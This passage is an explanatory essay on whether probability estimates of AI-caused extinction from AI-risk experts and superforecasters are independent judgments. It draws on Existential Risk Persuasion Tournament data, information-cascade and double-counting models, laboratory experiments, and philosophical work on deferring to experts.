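# Are AI extinction estimates independent judgments? Deference and group identity among AI-risk experts and superforecasters

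## The disputed numbers and what independence would mean

For years, people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) have estimated the probability that it will cause human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent outcome. A person's p(doom) is the probability they state. There are no past cases to check these figures against, so readers deciding how worried to be tend to ask who gives which figure and how many others agree.

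Many people who work on AI or its risks give AI-caused extinction a substantial probability, usually several per cent or more. They are called concerned experts here. Superforecasters, who are generalists with an unusually good record on short-run questions, mostly put it below one per cent. One explanation for the gap is that the concerned experts belong to a close network that shares the same arguments and figures, so a great many of their estimates rest on the evidence of a few people. But superforecasters also know one another, so a similar doubt can be raised about their estimates.

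### The size of the gap

The standard measurement comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Participants forecast threats to humanity's survival, argued about them in teams and revised their figures. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives a median probability of AI-caused extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100 of 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. For an AI-caused catastrophe (more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years), the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

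| Outcome caused by AI | Group | Respondents | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

By 2100 the experts' extinction figure is about eight times the superforecasters'. For 2030 it is 200 times, though few people have any practice in telling 0.02% from 0.0001%. (The wording of a question can also shift answers in this range a great deal, which is a separate source of error.)

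The 3% is the median answer of only 29 people, so about half of them gave that or less, and an AI expert in the XPT is not necessarily a concerned one. The gap was wider in a later study, for which the Forecasting Research Institute sought out 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Because the study brought together people who disagreed, that gap is a poor guide to what a typical AI researcher thinks.

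The groups also disagree about risks other than AI. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives medians of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed individual risks in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction by nuclear war at 0.5% and superforecasters put it at 0.07%, a ratio nearly as large as for AI. For asteroids and other natural causes, the two groups gave virtually the same answer, about 0.004%. Karger thinks they agree where history supplies a usable base rate. Any explanation based only on social ties among AI-risk researchers also has to account for the nuclear experts' higher estimates, although there were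 only 12 nuclear experts and they may have belonged to some of the same social circles.

Different expectations about the pace of AI explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants had to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can replace human labour across the board, arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports that, among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, which reduced the ratio between the groups from about nine to six. The two groups have since nearly converged on timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a newer and broader panel made in spring 2026. Both groups see an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median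 year, if that happens, is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

Superforecasters now also think AI will probably do serious harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), their median probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 is 70%, compared with 62% for the experts. The median expert on that panel gives an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, defined as in the XPT, a 2% chance if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The remaining dispute is mostly about how likely powerful and sometimes harmful AI is to kill nearly everyone.

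Track records do not settle whose extinction estimates are right. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's short-run questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the example of MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving. Experts had assigned a 21.4% probability to the result that language models later achieved, and superforecasters 9.3%. The experts were closer on AI progress, but someone who predicts benchmark scores well can still be wrong about extinction.

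### Who the forecasters were

The tournament's working paper lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the organiser's posts, including Hadshar's, swap the two numbers. That cannot be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, more than the 80 those posts list.

Of the 80 experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate, and 15 were generalists who study long-run risks to humanity. The organisers wrote to research groups, university departments and companies, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that about 500 people applied, and he called the group "in many ways a convenience sample" of people with relevant knowledge who were willing to spend four months on the project. The 3% is therefore not a representative estimate of opinion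 in the AI field.

The title of superforecaster comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran from 2011. Thousands of volunteers forecast world events for a tournament set up by a US intelligence research agency, and the project gave the title to its best performers. The questions covered topics such as foreign elections, the price of gold and protests, and the answers came within a year or two. It is unknown whether skill at such questions carries over to forecasts about the year 2100.

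Many of the experts have ties to two overlapping communities, effective altruism and the rationalist community. Effective altruism began around 2010, and its members try to work out where money or a career does the most good. A large part of the movement came to rank preventing human extinction near the top. The rationalist community is interested in how to reason well under uncertainty. It grew up around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI since the 2000s. People post and criticize estimates on the communities' public forums, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. The communities share funders, above all Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), and have close ties to research groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and, until it closed in 2024, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

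The researchers who measured the gap also had ties to this community. Three months before the tournament opened, the Future of Humanity Institute published their report, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), which discussed how to get better forecasts in a field where feedback on accuracy comes slowly.

About 42% of the XPT's experts and 9% of its superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. These figures are the most commonly cited evidence for the network explanation, and they show that the experts had far more contact with the movement, although more than half had never been to a meetup. The 42% covers experts in every field, including climate, not just the 32 who worked on AI. Attendance is also a crude measure of contact, because it includes people who went once out of curiosity and leaves out people who have read LessWrong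 daily for ten years without meeting another reader.

### What a reported probability contains

Two estimates are independent here if learning that one is wrong gives no reason to think the other is wrong too. Suppose people who look into AI risk on their own are three times as likely to become alarmed if the danger is real as if it is not. One alarmed person then raises the odds of danger by a factor of 3, and five who looked into it separately raise them by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. If only one looked into it and the other four took that person's word, the factor is only 3, although a survey would record the same five answers.

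It is hard to tell from people's estimates whether they examined the question themselves, because an estimate can be either an independent impression or an all-things-considered view. An independent impression is what a person would believe from the evidence and arguments alone, before giving any weight to other people's opinions. An all-things-considered view is what the person believes after giving those opinions weight. For example, an engineer might work through the arguments about AI and arrive at 2%, then move to 6% after learning that four colleagues whose judgement she trusts all say 10%. Her independent impression is still 2%, but her all-things-considered view is now 6%.

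She wasn't wrong to move, since her colleagues may know something, and 6% may well be the better number for making a decision. It is the worse number for someone collecting opinions, because it already reflects the colleagues' 10%, and a collector who also asks the colleagues counts their view twice. A survey that asks only for a probability can get either 6% or her original estimate.

### Four reasons for agreement

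Members of a group may agree because they saw the same evidence, heard the same arguments, or copied one another's conclusions, or because the group attracted people who already held the view. How much their agreement counts as evidence depends heavily on which of these explains it.

Lack of independence is harmless when it comes from shared evidence. Astronomers agree on the date of the next solar eclipse because they all use the same orbital data. Their estimates are far from independent, but this isn't a problem because the data are good and anyone can inspect them. Their agreement is a useful check against calculation errors, though it would be a mistake to count each estimate as new data. For AI, the shared evidence includes benchmark results and the observed behaviour of existing systems, and two people may agree because both have read it correctly. But this evidence bears much less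 directly on extinction than orbital data do on eclipses, so more depends on how people interpret it.

Selection can make agreement misleading even when people form their views independently. A survey of monks would find near-unanimous belief in God, and each monk may have come to that belief alone. Their agreement is still poor evidence that God exists, because people who considered the question and concluded otherwise did not become monks. Similarly, a researcher who finds the case for AI extinction weak has little reason to build a career on it. Those who do enter the field may hold sincere and carefully reached opinions, but their rate of agreement is uninformative unless someone also counts the people who examined the case and turned away from the field.

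The XPT's participants were also self-selected. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong. He also told Rodriguez and Harris that he suspected some of the most worried experts stayed out because they would rather spend the time reducing the risks. Both kinds of absence would make the measured gap between the groups smaller than the real one. Experts with no interest in existential risk, however, were unlikely to volunteer for a four-month tournament about it, and their absence would make the measured gap larger.

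Hearing the same arguments falls somewhere between shared evidence and copying. A listener who weighs an argument before accepting it has exercised some judgment, so if many competent listeners accept it, that is some evidence in its favor. But their agreement is no evidence about arguments they never heard. If the arguments they heard were balanced, the case is much like that of the astronomers. If the selection was lopsided, everyone errs in the same direction. Their estimates are then not independent, even though each of them can truthfully report an independent impression, formed by thinking the question through without deferring to anybody.

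Copying another person's estimate undermines independence the most. Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris an exchange in which an expert based forecasts on a book by Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher whose *The Precipice* (2020) puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at 10%. A superforecaster answered that this was one philosopher's opinion and no evidence at all. The superforecaster had a point if the expert simply adopted Ord's number, because the forecast then added nothing about AI to Ord's own, except perhaps the expert's judgement that Ord is worth trusting. But the book also contains arguments that may have persuaded the expert, and an outsider can't tell from the citation which happened.

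The same difficulty affects the whole debate, because a survey response doesn't show how the respondent arrived at it. A researcher who has gone to effective altruism meetups since 2015 and now gives AI extinction a 10% chance may have gone because she was already worried, or become worried there through arguments she found good. She may have read the same technical papers as everyone else, or picked up the number from people she admired. A hundred such responses clustered around 10% are no more informative about the cause than one.

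More suggestive patterns are also ambiguous. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range AI-risk forecasts. We would expect this if proponents mostly hear from people who agree with them, but also if they find their own reasons obvious. Karger and colleagues attribute it to people seeking confirming evidence on questions where the facts won't prove them wrong for a long time. Separating these explanations requires other data, such as what people believed before they joined a group or what they say before they hear from its other members.

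### The same question for superforecasters

The same questions about independence apply to the low estimates. Superforecasters may agree on a small probability because they looked at the same base rates and read them correctly. They may also agree because the Good Judgment Project selected people who did well on one kind of question, where predicting against dramatic change tends to be right. They share training, a vocabulary and a forum, where Karger said they coordinate what to do next. He used that forum to recruit for the XPT.

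For questions about the distant future, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say, because the true outcome comes too late to score. Superforecasters did better at this than experts, and people with high scores gave lower risk estimates. That is weaker support for the low numbers than it might seem, because the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts, and the superforecasters' whole advantage lay in predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that this may be because they are "a relatively small social group" who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions outnumber the 29 AI experts three to one, but that would be a reason to side with them only if they had reached their low figures more or less separately.

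## How copying spreads a belief: information cascades and double counting

A group can come to agree based on very little evidence, even if all its members reason carefully. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, and Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently showed how this happens. Both papers model people who face the same decision one after another, where each person has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose. Sooner or later it becomes rational to follow the earlier choices and ignore one's own evidence. From then on, the choices add no information. Economists call this an information cascade.

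### When following others is rational

Suppose researchers decide in turn whether to sign a letter warning that AI threatens human extinction. To keep the arithmetic simple, the danger starts out equally likely to be real or not. Each researcher privately finds evidence that has a 60% chance of pointing the right way, and wants to sign only if the danger is more likely real than not. They can see who signed before them, but not why.

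Ann goes first and has only her own evidence, so she signs if it points to danger. Ben can tell what she found from her choice. If she signed and his evidence also points to danger, he signs too. If his evidence points the other way, the two findings cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Carla decides third. If only one of Ann and Ben signed, their findings cancel and Carla relies on her own evidence, just as Ann did. If both signed, Ann must have found evidence of danger, while Ben either found it too or found the opposite and signed because of the coin. The chance that both sign is 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.2), or 48%, if the danger is real, and 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.3), or 28%, if it isn't. The two signatures therefore favour danger by 12 to 7. If Carla's own evidence is contrary, it counts 3 to 2 against danger, which still leaves odds of 8 to 7 in favour, so she signs regardless of what she found.

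Dev, who comes after Carla, knows that she would have signed in any case, so he learns nothing from her signature. He is therefore in the same position she was, and he signs too, as does everyone after him. Two refusals at the start would likewise lead everyone after them to refuse.

If each person's evidence is right with probability p, the chance of a correct cascade after two people is p(p + 1)/2 and the chance of a wrong one is (1 − p)(2 − p)/2. With probability p(1 − p), there is no cascade yet, and the next two people are in the same position as the first two. A cascade almost always starts within ten people; at 60% accuracy, the chance that none does is below 0.1%.

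| Accuracy of each person's evidence | Correct cascade after two people | No cascade yet | Wrong cascade after two people | Cascades that are wrong in the end | Error rate of one person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 24% | 28% | 37% | 40% |
| 75% | 66% | 19% | 16% | 19% | 25% |
| 90% | 86% | 9% | 6% | 6% | 10% |

If each researcher's own finding is right 60% of the time, the whole line is wrong 37% of the time, hardly better than the 40% for one person working alone. If 101 researchers instead shared their findings and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

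Carla's choice is reasonable, because signing is right 53% of the time even when her own evidence points against it. But the people behind her can't tell from her signature what she found. The problem is worse if Ann's evidence is known to be slightly better than everyone else's, because Ben then follows her instead of tossing a coin, and her evidence alone determines what the whole line does.

In Banerjee's restaurant example, as Eyster and Rabin (2010) retell it, diners start out 51% confident that restaurant A is better than restaurant B, and each has an equally reliable private tip. If the first diner goes to A, so does everyone else, even if every later diner has a tip in favour of B.

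### Why cascades break easily

A long cascade contains no more evidence than a short one. After a thousand signatures, the odds of danger are still 12 to 7, the same as after Ann and Ben signed. Suppose someone now publishes a finding that points to no danger, and such findings are right only 54% of the time, so it is weaker than any single researcher's private evidence. The odds of danger drop to a little under 3 to 2. Private evidence against danger, at 3 to 2, is now just enough to outweigh them, so the next researcher acts on her own evidence again.

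Bikhchandani and colleagues offer a possible case from a village in New Mexico. Growers began planting a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed, and the share planting it rose from zero to 60% between 1945 and 1947. Two years later it had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided the corn tasted worse.

Because cascades are fragile, new public evidence can correct wrong ones. If each person's private evidence is right 75% of the time, 81% of lines are in a correct cascade by the thousandth person. That share rises to 86% if an average of one more piece of equally reliable evidence becomes public along the way, and to 98% with an average of ten.

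If a group's view about AI rests on a cascade, modest public news should make many of its members change their minds suddenly. A group's estimates that barely move through years of news must be stable for some other reason.

### Why announced probabilities are different

The model depends on signing being a yes-or-no choice. When Carla signs after Ann and Ben, her signature looks the same whether or not her own evidence supported signing. Suppose she announced a probability instead, which would be 72% if her evidence supported signing and 53% if it didn't. Dev would then know which way her evidence pointed. He could add his own and announce the result, and no evidence would be lost. Eyster and Rabin credit In Ho Lee with proving in 1993 that rational observers converge on the truth when people's actions fully reveal their beliefs.

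People state p(doom) as a probability, so a strict cascade is a poor model of how it spreads. Rounding hides small differences, as when someone only ever says "about 10%", but even a fairly coarse scale helps a great deal. In a calculation by Eyster and Rabin with evenly spaced answers, the upper limit on the probability of a wrong herd is 19 times lower with eleven possible answers than with two. XPT participants used a much finer scale, with figures as low as 0.0001%.

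The strict cascade model fits other decisions in the AI debate better. Taking a job in AI safety, signing an open letter and funding a research group are all choices between a few options, and outsiders see the choice without the reasoning. A field could therefore grow partly because people copy earlier choices. Anyone who then judged the strength of the case by the size of the field would be counting some choices that add no information, because the people who made them were following others.

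The result for exact probabilities also depends on conditions that the AI debate doesn't meet. Dev has to know that Carla spoke after Ann and Ben, that she had heard both of them, and that she weighed their figures as he would have. Someone who reads twenty p(doom) figures on a web page usually doesn't know which forecasters had seen the others' figures, and so has to guess how much new information each figure adds.

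### Counting the same evidence again

Double counting means treating estimates that rest on the same source as if each were new evidence, which is the easiest assumption to make. A crowd whose members have imitated one another supplies much less information than its size suggests, and correcting fully for this takes a lot of reasoning. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) consider it unrealistic to expect that much reasoning from people who see all their neighbours choose the same restaurant, stock or drug.

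Eyster and Rabin modelled what happens when nobody corrects for copying. People in their model understand that others have private evidence, but overlook that others have also learned from the choices of those before them. A rational diner who sees 100 people in a row choose restaurant A treats their choices as evidence of about two tips in its favour, while a naive diner treats them as evidence of 100.

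The effect is easiest to follow in odds. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor, and the logarithms of these factors add up, which is why the model uses log-odds. Suppose four people announce their p(doom) in turn, all starting from 1%. Ann and Ben each find evidence that triples the odds of doom, while Carla and Dev each find evidence that cuts the odds to a third. The four findings cancel out, so someone who knew all four would still say 1%.

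Each tripling of the odds counts as +1 and each cut as −1. Ann reports +1. Ben adds his own finding to hers and correctly reports +2. Carla should subtract 1 from Ben's figure and report +1. Instead she treats Ann's +1 and Ben's +2 as separate evidence, adds them, subtracts 1 for her own finding and reports +2. Dev adds +1, +2 and +2, subtracts 1 and reports +4. Four triplings multiply the odds by 81, which puts his p(doom) at 45%.

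| Speaker | Own evidence | Correct report | Report with double counting | Double counting if the evidence comes in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | odds × 3 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 0.34% |
| Ben | odds × 3 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0.11% |
| Carla | odds ÷ 3 | 2.9% | 8.3% | 0.11% |
| Dev | odds ÷ 3 | 1% | 45% | 0.01% |

Dev's report weights the four pieces of evidence 4, 2, 1 and 1. Ann's evidence reaches him once from Ann, once through Ben and twice through Carla, whose report already counted it twice. Ben's reaches him twice, and Carla's and his own count once each. If the line continues, the weight on Ann's evidence doubles with each report. By the tenth, it counts 256 times and makes up half the total weight, while the tenth speaker's own evidence counts once.

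In the last column of the table, the two sceptical findings come first, and the same four pieces of evidence lead to 0.01% instead of 45%. Two communities with the same evidence could end up as far apart as the concerned experts and the superforecasters only because one heard from worried people first and the other from unworried people. The example shows only that this is possible. The order of evidence could distort the superforecasters' low estimates as easily as the concerned experts' high ones.

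Naive listeners also become too confident, which rational ones rarely do. Someone who starts at even odds and reasons correctly has at most about a 1-in-99 chance of becoming 99% confident of a falsehood, however the information arrives. By the same rule, if AI poses no extinction danger, a rational person who starts with a 1% estimate has at most a 1-in-11 chance of ever reaching 10%. In Eyster and Rabin's simulations, about 11% of naive groups became completely confident of the wrong answer. By the tenth speaker, a naive person was roughly 50 times as likely as a rational one to hold a strongly mistaken belief. If large errors do enough harm, naive people would do better on average to ignore everyone else, but rational people never would.

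Late evidence hardly matters in such a group, so double counting makes opinion stubborn where a cascade leaves it brittle.

Taken literally, the model overstates the effect of double counting. Nearly every group in it ends up certain, whereas the median estimate among the XPT's AI experts was 3%, far from certainty that AI will kill everyone. In the model, a group can hold a middling estimate for long only if later evidence keeps pointing the other way from the early reports. People don't add up every number they hear, and many discount at least some of the overlap. The weights 4, 2, 1, 1 are best read as the extreme case of an error that most people probably make in a milder form.

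### Repeated averaging in a network

People who hear a colleague's estimate often move part of the way towards it. The statistician Morris DeGroot modelled this in 1974. In each round of his model, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and those of the people they listen to, until the opinions settle. Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel built on this idea in 2003 and used the term persuasion bias for the underlying error, in which people keep treating what they hear from their contacts as independent information, although much of it comes from the same third parties or is their own opinion repeated back to them.

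In a hypothetical group, a well-known researcher puts p(doom) at 20%, and four colleagues each put it at 1%. The colleagues talk to the researcher but not to one another. In every round, the researcher adopts the plain average of all five estimates, and each colleague adopts the average of their own estimate and the researcher's.

After one round the researcher is at 4.8%, the average of the five original estimates. If the colleagues adopted that figure and everyone stopped, each person's estimate would have counted once. But in the same round the colleagues have moved to 10.5%, because half of their new opinion is the researcher's old 20%. In the next round those higher estimates raise the researcher's to about 9.4%, while the colleagues come down to about 7.7%. They all end up at 8.3%. The researcher's original opinion makes up 5/13 of the result, or 38%, and each colleague's makes up 2/13,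 or 15%.

The researcher's extra weight comes entirely from being well connected, and it would be the same if they knew less about AI than the others. A person's influence on the group's opinion also depends on their place in the network in the version that Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson analysed in 2010. If everyone in a team listens equally to everyone else, the team reaches the plain average in one round and nobody has extra influence, though their starting opinions may still share a source.

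Averaging explains moderate estimates better than adding does, because an average can't fall outside the range of opinions in the group. It also leads people to cluster near the view of whoever is most connected. The model describes what happens if people who work on AI risk defer to a few well-connected people, but surveys are needed to find out how much they actually do.

### What people do in the laboratory

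Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997) tested the cascade model with two urns. One held two light balls and one dark ball, and the other held one light ball and two dark ones. The experimenters chose an urn at random and privately showed each participant one ball drawn from it. Participants then took turns announcing which urn they thought it was, hearing one another's guesses but not knowing what colours the others had seen. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses made one possible, and some of these settled on the wrong urn.

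Later experiments showed that people often fail to follow others when they should. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 such experiments. When the evidence favoured following others against one's own signal, most players stuck with their own signal. The average player gave it up only when it was more than twice as likely to be wrong as right, although anything above even odds would have justified doing so. Weizsäcker calculated that players in those situations earned 53% of what they could have, only slightly more than by choosing at random. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, objected that the analysis estimated the quality of the signals instead of using the values the experimenters had set, which could make players look less rational than they were.

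Estimates of AI risk could still spread by copying even if people are as stubborn as this evidence suggests, because a person can give too little weight to others overall and still give far too much of that weight to whoever spoke first. Eyster and Rabin argue that experimenters have concentrated on the total weight people give to others, while how people divide that weight does more to determine whether a group finds the truth.

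*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested double counting directly. Participants estimated how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers each produced an unbiased but imprecise estimate. In one round these were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The control group saw all four numbers. The other group saw the first computer's 12 and reports from three intermediaries, each of whom had averaged the 12 with one of the remaining numbers, so that group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6.

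Both groups had the same information, because participants who saw overlapping reports could recover each original number by doubling the intermediary's report and subtracting 12. Anyone who averaged the four visible numbers would count the 12 far too heavily and answer 9.88. The median answer in this round was 7.95 in the control group and 9.2 in the group with overlapping reports, according to Enke and Zimmermann's 2013 draft.

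Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant across ten such rounds, from 0 for fully correcting for the overlap to 1 for not correcting at all. The typical participant scored 0.68 in the group with overlapping reports and 0.05 in the group without them. Each group had 47 people. Tripling the stakes made no difference, and participants didn't improve from one round to the next. The researchers estimate that about 17% of participants corrected almost perfectly, while the rest corrected very little.

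The error also persisted in more realistic settings. In an experimental market with 144 traders in each condition, those who received overlapping reports scored 0.69, and prices were too high when the repeated number was high and too low when it was low. In another test, participants read two newspaper articles with overlapping forecasts of German economic growth and again gave the shared part too much weight. Enke and Zimmermann acknowledge that tests of persuasion bias in whole networks have had mixed results.

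Most of these participants double-counted even though they had a diagram of who had talked to whom and had passed questions about how the reports came about. People comparing p(doom) figures have no such diagram, so they should find the task harder. But participants who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability made the error less, and AI researchers and superforecasters would presumably score higher than the average student in Bonn. The error also disappeared for the typical participant in a simpler version of the task, and shrank a great deal when the experimenters drew attention to the overlap. So people who know about double counting and can see where the overlap lies have a good chance of avoiding it.

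### What the LessWrong community knew

Many concerned experts belong to a community that has long known about this problem. The reference entry *Information Cascades* on the community's forum, LessWrong, warns that people who update on one another's beliefs may each act rationally and still produce a "self-reinforcing community opinion". This definition is broader than the economists' and also covers double counting. The posts listed under the entry go back to March 2009, the forum's early days. One from that month offers a tool that hides comments' authors and vote counts, so that readers can judge a comment before they know who wrote it or how popular it is.

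In March 2019 two members offered up to $800 in prizes for work on what they called info-cascades. In their example, hundreds of medical papers had come to treat it as established that a certain protein damages muscle in patients with a rare disease. The papers had mostly cited one another, and the evidence for the claim had not grown. One of the two members put up half of the prize money through Metaculus AI, a new platform for AI forecasts, partly to help people in AI safety and policy avoid such cascades. The standard model assumes yes-or-no choices, so they asked specifically how to model the problem for continuous quantities, such as probabilistic forecasts.

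Commenters suggested two remedies. The first was to report the parts of an estimate separately. A forecaster might say that her own model gives 25%, that the consensus is 90%, and that she weights them equally to get 57.5%. Readers could then take the 25% as her independent impression and ignore the rest. The second was a method that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for networks of probabilities, in which each message leaves out whatever the sender learned from the receiver. It gives exact results only if the network has no loops, and three people who are all friends with one another form a loop.

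The discussion shows that people in the community had thought about double counting. It is much weaker evidence that they avoid it in practice. To avoid it, they need to know where an estimate came from, and someone who posts only "my p(doom) is 10%" hasn't given that information.

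## How much agreement is worth when estimates share a source

Readers who can't find out who copied whom can still ask how much a set of overlapping estimates is worth. One answer is the effective number of opinions, which is the number of fully independent estimates that would be as informative as the set. For n equally accurate people whose errors have an average correlation of r, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

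The formula goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which covers decision-makers who consult several sources that tend to err together. A group of n people counts as n if their errors are unrelated (r = 0) and as one person if they always make the same error (r = 1). Even a mild correlation lowers the count sharply. Fifty experts count as about 8.5 when r is 0.1, and as about 2 when r is 0.5.

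| Correlation of errors (r) | 5 people | 29 people | 50 people | 88 people | Limit for any number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.6 | 18.6 | 25.3 | 32.1 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the correlation r were 0.3 among both the 29 AI experts and the 88 superforecasters in the XPT, the superforecasters would count for only slightly more than the experts, despite being three times as numerous. If r were 0.3 among the superforecasters and 0.1 among the experts, the experts would count for more than twice as much as the superforecasters. If those two values were swapped, the superforecasters would count for almost three times as much as the experts.

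The limit in the last column is 1/r. We can split each person's error into a part that everyone shares, perhaps because they all heard the same faulty argument, and a private part. The correlation r is the shared part's fraction of the total variance. Averaging n people divides the private variance by n but leaves the shared variance unchanged, so if one person's error has a variance of 1, the average has a variance of r + (1 − r)/n. An average of m independent people has a variance of 1/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula. As n grows, the variance approaches r, which is the variance of an average of 1/r independent people.

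For p(doom), a person's error is best understood as the distance between their estimate and the one that someone who knew all the available evidence and reasoned well about it would give. Suppose a typical estimate is off by a factor of 10 in the odds. The average (in log-odds) of 50 independent estimates would typically be off by a factor of only 1.4. If the correlation between people's errors (r) were 0.1, the average would be off by a factor of 2.2, and if r were 0.5, by a factor of 5.2. With an r of 0.5, asking a million more people would reduce that factor only to 5.1.

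### What the effective number leaves open

Nobody has measured r for extinction estimates. Measuring it would require knowing each person's error, and therefore the right answer. We can't infer r from the spread of the estimates, because the spread reflects only the private errors. If a bad argument raised every estimate in a group fivefold, the ratios between the estimates would stay the same. Close agreement doesn't show that r is high either, since people who all judged the evidence correctly would also agree.

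On questions that have already resolved, both groups in the XPT underestimated AI progress, so their errors were in the same direction, both within and across the groups. That is a reason to doubt that r is zero, but it provides little evidence about the size of r for extinction, where people rely on different arguments and much less data.

The formula also describes a plain average, in which everyone has the same weight. Suppose nine people copy one another exactly and a tenth, who is equally accurate, works alone. The average correlation between pairs is 0.8, which gives an effective number of 1.2. But someone who knew about the copying could average the tenth person's estimate with just one of the nine, and so have two independent estimates. Knowing who relied on whom can therefore make the combined estimate much more accurate, even if nobody changes their own.

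A low effective number of estimates is a reason for less confidence in them, but it doesn't show whether they are too high or too low. If the AI experts in the XPT count as only two or three independent forecasters, their 3% is less reliable than it looks, and the right figure could be 0.3% or 20%. Readers should therefore move less far towards the experts' figure than they would if the estimates were independent, whether they are moving up from 0.1% or down from 30%.

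### When a follower adds nothing

Philosophers have debated whether a person who relies on someone else's opinion adds anything at all. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who has to choose between two experts and wonders whether to side with the one more colleagues agree with. His main example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru because they hold all the same opinions, but Goldman argues that a novice who has heard the guru should give no extra weight to the followers' agreement.

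His argument uses likelihood ratios. Let H be a hypothesis, such as that AI poses a serious danger of extinction, and let X be someone who believes it. X's belief multiplies the odds of H by

P(X believes H, given that H is true) / P(X believes H, given that H is false)

If a second person, Y, also believes H, the novice should multiply the odds again by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

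A blind follower agrees with X whether X is right or wrong, so the second ratio is 1/1 and the follower's agreement doesn't change the odds. Goldman points out that the follower needn't be completely blind for this to happen. If Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, the ratio is 0.8/0.8, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

For example, if the leader has a 60% chance of believing in the danger when it is real and a 20% chance when it isn't, the leader's belief triples the odds that the danger is real.

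| Second person | Agrees if the leader is right | Agrees if the leader is wrong | Factor added | Combined factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind follower | 100% | 100% | 1 | 3 |
| Follower who agrees most of the time, regardless of the truth | 80% | 80% | 1 | 3 |
| Follower who catches half of the leader's mistakes | 100% | 50% | 2 | 6 |
| Independent investigator as good as the leader | 60% | 20% | 3 | 9 |

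Goldman describes two ways for Y to be at least partly independent of X. Y can form a belief without relying on X, as a second eyewitness or a scientist with a separate experiment does. Or Y can listen to X's reasons, think of objections X never considered, and agree only after finding that those objections fail. In both cases Y might have rejected H even though X accepted it.

A small group can therefore outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or less dependent on one another. In Goldman's example, creationists wouldn't become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that, without evidence to the contrary, a novice may assume that experts are independent and simply count them. Goldman rejected this default because people in the same field so often share an influence, even if they haven't influenced each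 other directly. His position seems safer for AI risk, where many of the concerned experts read the same forums.

### Followers who judge whom to trust

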